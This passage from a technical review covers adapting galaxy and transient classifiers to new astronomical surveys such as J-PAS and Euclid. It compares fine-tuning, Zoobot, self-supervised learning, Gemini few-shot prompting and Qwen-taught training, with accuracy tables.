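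Retraining has also helped with other kinds of objects, including transients in the test by Pranshu and colleagues and diffuse galaxies in DES, where it raised recall from about 78% to 97%.

Labels for the new survey sometimes already exist in an older catalogue. *Pushing automated morphological classifications to their limits with the Dark Energy Survey* (2020) describes networks trained on DES images of galaxies brighter than magnitude 17.7 that already had a classification. The team then used the networks to classify about 27 million galaxies down to magnitude 21.5, which is 33 times fainter. The results for faint galaxies agree with other properties, such as how concentrated their light is, but as with the warped galaxies, this agreement is only weak evidence of the error rate.

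### Labels and simulations together in J-PAS

Labels from the new survey can also correct a classifier trained on simulated data. López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026, *J-PAS*) sorted objects from J-PAS, a Spanish survey with 54 narrow filters, into stars, galaxies, and nearer and more distant quasars (the very bright centres of some galaxies). Their classifier used brightness measurements and a code for each object's apparent shape, not images.

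The study used about 1.5 million simulated objects and a much smaller real sample of 52,020 objects before quality cuts. The real labels came from spectra, so they did not depend on anyone's visual judgement. Training on simulations alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.73 on real data, training on real labels alone gave 0.79, and training on simulations and then on real labels gave 0.82.

Distant quasars, which made up at most about 2% of the real sample, gained most. Their F1 score was 0.37 with simulations alone, 0.55 with real labels alone and 0.66 with both. López-Cano and colleagues did not include label-free adaptation in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement unlabelled objects could have provided.

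### One network for many surveys

A network trained on several surveys from the start is less likely to rely on the noise or blur of any one of them. Zoobot, the main example for galaxy shapes, was trained on 842,000 images from five telescopes, with labels that Galaxy Zoo volunteers had produced over 14 years (*Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, 2024). *Galaxy Zoo Evo* (Walmsley, Bamford and colleagues, 2025) presents a later public collection of 104 million labels for 823,000 images from four telescopes.

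The projects asked different questions, so the network has separate outputs for each project's version of a question, 88 tasks in all. If a project never asked a question, the number of votes N in the loss given at the start of this reference is zero. The empty set of votes has probability 1, so the loss is −log 1 = 0. Each image therefore trains only the outputs for questions that volunteers answered about it. A "yes" to the old SDSS bar question doesn't have to match "strong bar" in DECaLS, but both help to train the same representation.

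*Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images* compares networks pretrained only on everyday photographs with networks also pretrained on galaxy images, after fine-tuning both on five new tasks. The added galaxy pretraining reduced the error rate by 31% on average, which would lower a 10% error rate to 6.9%. Larger networks brought only modest further gains, and the paper recommends labelling well-chosen images over relying on size alone.

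Training on many surveys cannot restore detail that a telescope did not record. *Galaxy Zoo DESI* applied a jointly trained network to all three Legacy Surveys, including galaxies fainter and smaller than those in earlier catalogues. It warns that the apparent shape of such galaxies is an increasingly poor guide to their true shape, even when the network predicts the volunteers' votes well.

### Euclid's own labels

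Euclid is the largest test so far of how Zoobot adapts to a new telescope. According to *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, the base network had never been trained on Euclid images. The team froze it and trained only a new final linear layer, which converts the network's representation of each image into answers to Euclid's questions. A linear layer can work only if the representation already separates the answers, so the base network must have learned features of discs, bars and arms that also apply to Euclid's much sharper images. Euclid labels were still needed to connect those features with the new questions.

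The first version of the model went into the mission's own processing software. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, the paper on that software, reports that the model has 22.5 million weights and was trained on 1.56 million Euclid labels from a one-month campaign in August 2024. A later version was trained on the full set of 2.9 million labels. This catalogue came out weeks after the images, compared with 3.5 to 5 years for earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues.

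The team asked only five volunteers to label most of the galaxies, whereas earlier projects had asked about 40. Each volunteer answers several questions, so the average galaxy has 25 labels. With 40 volunteers per galaxy, the same effort would have covered about 14,000 galaxies instead of 110,000. Vote fractions from five people are noisy, but the loss function accounts for that, and the team expected a wider variety of galaxies to help the network more than precise votes on fewer galaxies.

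For testing, 25 volunteers looked at each of 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. On galaxies where more than 80% of the volunteers agreed, the network was at least 95% accurate on all 13 questions and over 99% accurate on seven. Its predicted vote fractions were off by an average of 4 percentage points for edge-on discs and 17 for galaxies with two spiral arms.

Accuracy was lower on ambiguous galaxies, but some of those errors come from chance in the votes. If 45% of all volunteers would call a galaxy featured, a random group of 25 would still produce a majority for "featured" about 31% of the time, and a network that predicted exactly 45% would then be marked wrong.

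The tests do not cover 184,395 of the catalogue's 380,111 galaxies, which are fainter or smaller than any the team chose for volunteers. The team makes no claim about accuracy for these, although experts who inspected the results thought they looked similarly good. The labels for nearly half the catalogue therefore depend on the classifier transferring to a different kind of galaxy within the same survey.

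### Representations learned without labels

Self-supervised training teaches a network from images without labels. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, hid 90% of each image and trained a network to fill in the missing patches. To do this well, it has to learn how discs, arms and neighbouring galaxies usually look. They used 3 million Euclid images, and training took the equivalent of two weeks on one A100 graphics processor.

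This is another way to use unlabelled target images, and it needs neither alignment nor pseudo-labels. SwAV, which did best on the hospital slides, works on a similar principle. But the training doesn't indicate which differences between images matter to an astronomer. Many of the clearest features that Wu and Walmsley extracted from their network corresponded to image faults, such as saturated stars and reflections inside the telescope.

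Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data so that researchers can adapt them to many tasks. According to Xie and colleagues, AstroPT's developers trained it on about 300,000 Euclid images and matching brightness measurements, then tested it on Euclid. AION-1's test on galaxy shapes used images from the Legacy Surveys, which were also part of its training. These tests do not measure how well a model would perform on a survey it was not trained on.

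Xie and colleagues did test on an unseen survey, since their representation came from DINOv2, a network trained on everyday images and never on Euclid. With 1% of the labels, or roughly 400 to 900 per question, small classifiers did well on three questions and badly on spiral structure, where the classifier would have had only about 13 examples of the rare answer. Fine-tuning the last part of DINOv2 raised macro-F1 on that question only from 0.48 to 0.52.

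The labels were Zoobot's confident predictions, so the scores measure how well DINOv2's representation reproduces those predictions. This is easier than matching volunteers' labels on typical galaxies.

### Fifteen examples in a prompt

A general vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in words. It can do a new task from written instructions and a few examples, without changes to its weights. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini this way to separate real transients from artefacts in three surveys.

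For each survey, the prompt contained 15 examples with explanations written by astronomers. Each example had a new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. According to the instructions, a real source should leave a round spot in the difference image, a cosmic ray leaves a streak, and two misaligned images leave a bright patch beside a dark one. These rules apply to any camera, which may be why the approach worked on three telescopes with very different pixels.

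| Survey | Pixel scale (arcsec) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS | 0.25 | 94.1% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| MeerLICHT | 0.56 | 93.4% | 87.7% | 98.7% |
| ATLAS | 1.8 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 94.5% |

Gemini's average accuracy is 93%. In the comparison by Cabrera-Vives and colleagues, networks trained on other surveys scored only 63% to 70% on ATLAS, although that test used asteroids and Gemini's used explosive events. Networks trained on large labelled sets from the target survey commonly exceed 98%, so Gemini's error rate is more than three times theirs.

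Using three examples instead of 15 lowered accuracy on MeerLICHT by about 7 points, but using six lowered it by only 1.4. The choice of examples hardly mattered, since accuracy varied by about 0.2 points across the five sets of 15 that Stoppa and colleagues tried.

The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. Six months after the first test, Google had updated it under the same name, and its accuracy on MeerLICHT had risen from 93.4% to 96.2%. Astronomers who depend on a commercial model would have to repeat their tests regularly, because an update could also make results worse.

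About half the Pan-STARRS test images showed real transients, a far higher share than in an actual stream of detections. The results imply that Gemini classified about 5% of the artefacts as real. If only one detection in a hundred were real, precision would drop from 95% to about 16%.

Speed and cost are further obstacles. Stoppa and colleagues report that a large language model takes several seconds per object, while an ordinary network takes milliseconds. They expect Rubin to produce about 10 million alerts a night. At three seconds each, one night's alerts would take 347 days to process in sequence, and they estimated the cost at thousands of dollars a night. They suggest screening the alerts with a fast network and sending only the interesting or doubtful ones to the language model.

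### A general model as a teacher

Galaxy shapes were harder for general models to classify than transients. *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* tested open models on Euclid and on Cosmic Dawn, the set of deep HSC images that *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) covers. The test sets contained extra galaxies with rare answers. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of three models in the main comparison, answered 52% of the questions correctly for Cosmic Dawn and 57% for Euclid. Random guessing would have scored about 34%, and the study puts human accuracy at 73% for Cosmic Dawn and 69% for Euclid.

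Qwen classified every galaxy in both surveys as "no bar". Versions with up to 122 billion weights did at most about a point better overall than the one with 9 billion. The study did not test the strongest commercial models, which might do much better.

Although Qwen was too inaccurate to label galaxies directly, its probabilities contained enough information to train Zoobot. The training had two stages:

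1. Qwen answers every question for about 44,000 unlabelled galaxies. A small added branch of Zoobot learns to reproduce Qwen's probabilities, while the original network stays frozen.
2. The whole network is then fine-tuned on a limited number of galaxies with Galaxy Zoo labels.

The added branch computes a correction to Zoobot's representation. The correction starts at zero, so training begins with Zoobot's representation and changes it only as needed to fit Qwen's answers. Each question's weight is the probability that a volunteer would reach it. If Qwen gives a galaxy an 80% probability of being featured and a 90% probability of not being edge-on, the bar question gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

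Qwen's probabilities are a kind of pseudo-label, but they come from a different model with different training, so Zoobot does not just repeat its own mistakes, as it could with ordinary pseudo-labelling. It does learn Qwen's mistakes, such as the missing bars, and the second-stage labels have to correct them.

### Choosing which images to label

The same study used Qwen to choose which galaxies people should label. A random sample contains many ordinary galaxies and few rare ones. Choosing only the galaxies on which a model is most uncertain can yield many nearly identical cases. The study selected galaxies for both uncertainty and variety.

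For each question, let p₁ and p₂ be Qwen's highest and second-highest probabilities, and ρ the question's weight. The galaxy's total uncertainty is

a = Σ ρ (1 − (p₁ − p₂)).

If the probabilities for "no bar", "weak bar" and "strong bar" are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the uncertainty for that question is 1 − (0.55 − 0.35) = 0.80. With a weight of 0.72, the question adds 0.58 to the total. The program then multiplies each galaxy's full list of weighted answer probabilities from Qwen by √a and treats the result as a point in a space with many dimensions. It picks galaxies one at a time, favouring those far from all the galaxies already picked. Uncertain galaxies lie farther from the origin, and galaxies with different likely answers lie in different directions, so the sample includes many kinds of difficult case.

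The table shows accuracy on Cosmic Dawn, averaged over three training runs. The standard deviations are between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

| Labelled galaxies | Zoobot, random choice | Zoobot taught by Qwen, random choice | Zoobot taught by Qwen, galaxies chosen with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| 2,048 | 65.2% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| 8,192 | 66.5% | 69.4% | 70.7% |

The choice of galaxies added 4.5 points with 512 labels but only 1.3 with 8,192. The gain from the teaching rose from 1.6 points to 3.0 over the same range. The full method did about as well with 512 labels as plain fine-tuning did with 16 times as many (8,192). On Euclid, the full method reduced the number of labels needed by much less. It reached 85.5% with 512 labels, compared with 88.7% for 2,048 labels without it.

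The Cosmic Dawn result is more reliable than the Euclid one. For Cosmic Dawn, the study started from an older version of Zoobot, because the newer version had already trained on those images. The Euclid labels appear to come from the public catalogue, whose vote fractions are Zoobot's predictions. After training on 8,192 labels, the final network matched the Euclid labels 93% of the time, far above the 69% for people. Agreement that high would be surprising if the labels were volunteers' votes, but not if they came from a closely related network.

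The gain on an ordinary sample may also be smaller than the gain in the table, because the selection method and the test set both favour galaxies with unusual answers. Galaxies chosen this way are also unsuitable for measuring a classifier's accuracy on the whole survey, which requires a separate random sample like the one the Euclid team set aside.

### Labels, computing and evidence compared

The table sets the methods side by side. Each was tested on different images, so the results do not rank them.

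| Method | Tested by | Labels from the new survey | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a network from one survey | Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues | 300 to 500 clear cases per question | Short training of a small network | 95% accuracy on three yes-or-no questions |
| Adding a new final stage to Zoobot | *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* | 2.9 million answers | Training of the final stage only | At least 95% accuracy on clear cases |
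| Using a general image network unchanged | Xie and colleagues | About 400 to 900 per question | Training of small classifiers only | Macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.86 on three questions, 0.48 on spirals |
| Giving examples to Gemini | Stoppa and colleagues | 15 | Several seconds per object | 92% to 94% accuracy |
| Teaching Zoobot with Qwen | *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* | 512 to 8,192 galaxies | One H100 processor | 66% to 71% accuracy on Cosmic Dawn |

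The figures in the last row are low because the test was harder. It had 13 questions and many rare answers, and people scored only 73% on it. The 95% in the first row comes from clear cases with two possible answers.

Some methods reached similar figures without labels from the target survey. Thuruthipilly and colleagues matched only units and pixel scale, and their networks found about 95% of the known diffuse galaxies in KiDS that reached them. The adaptation method in *From Galaxy Zoo DECaLS to BASS/MzLS* reached 87.5% on the "smooth or featured" question.
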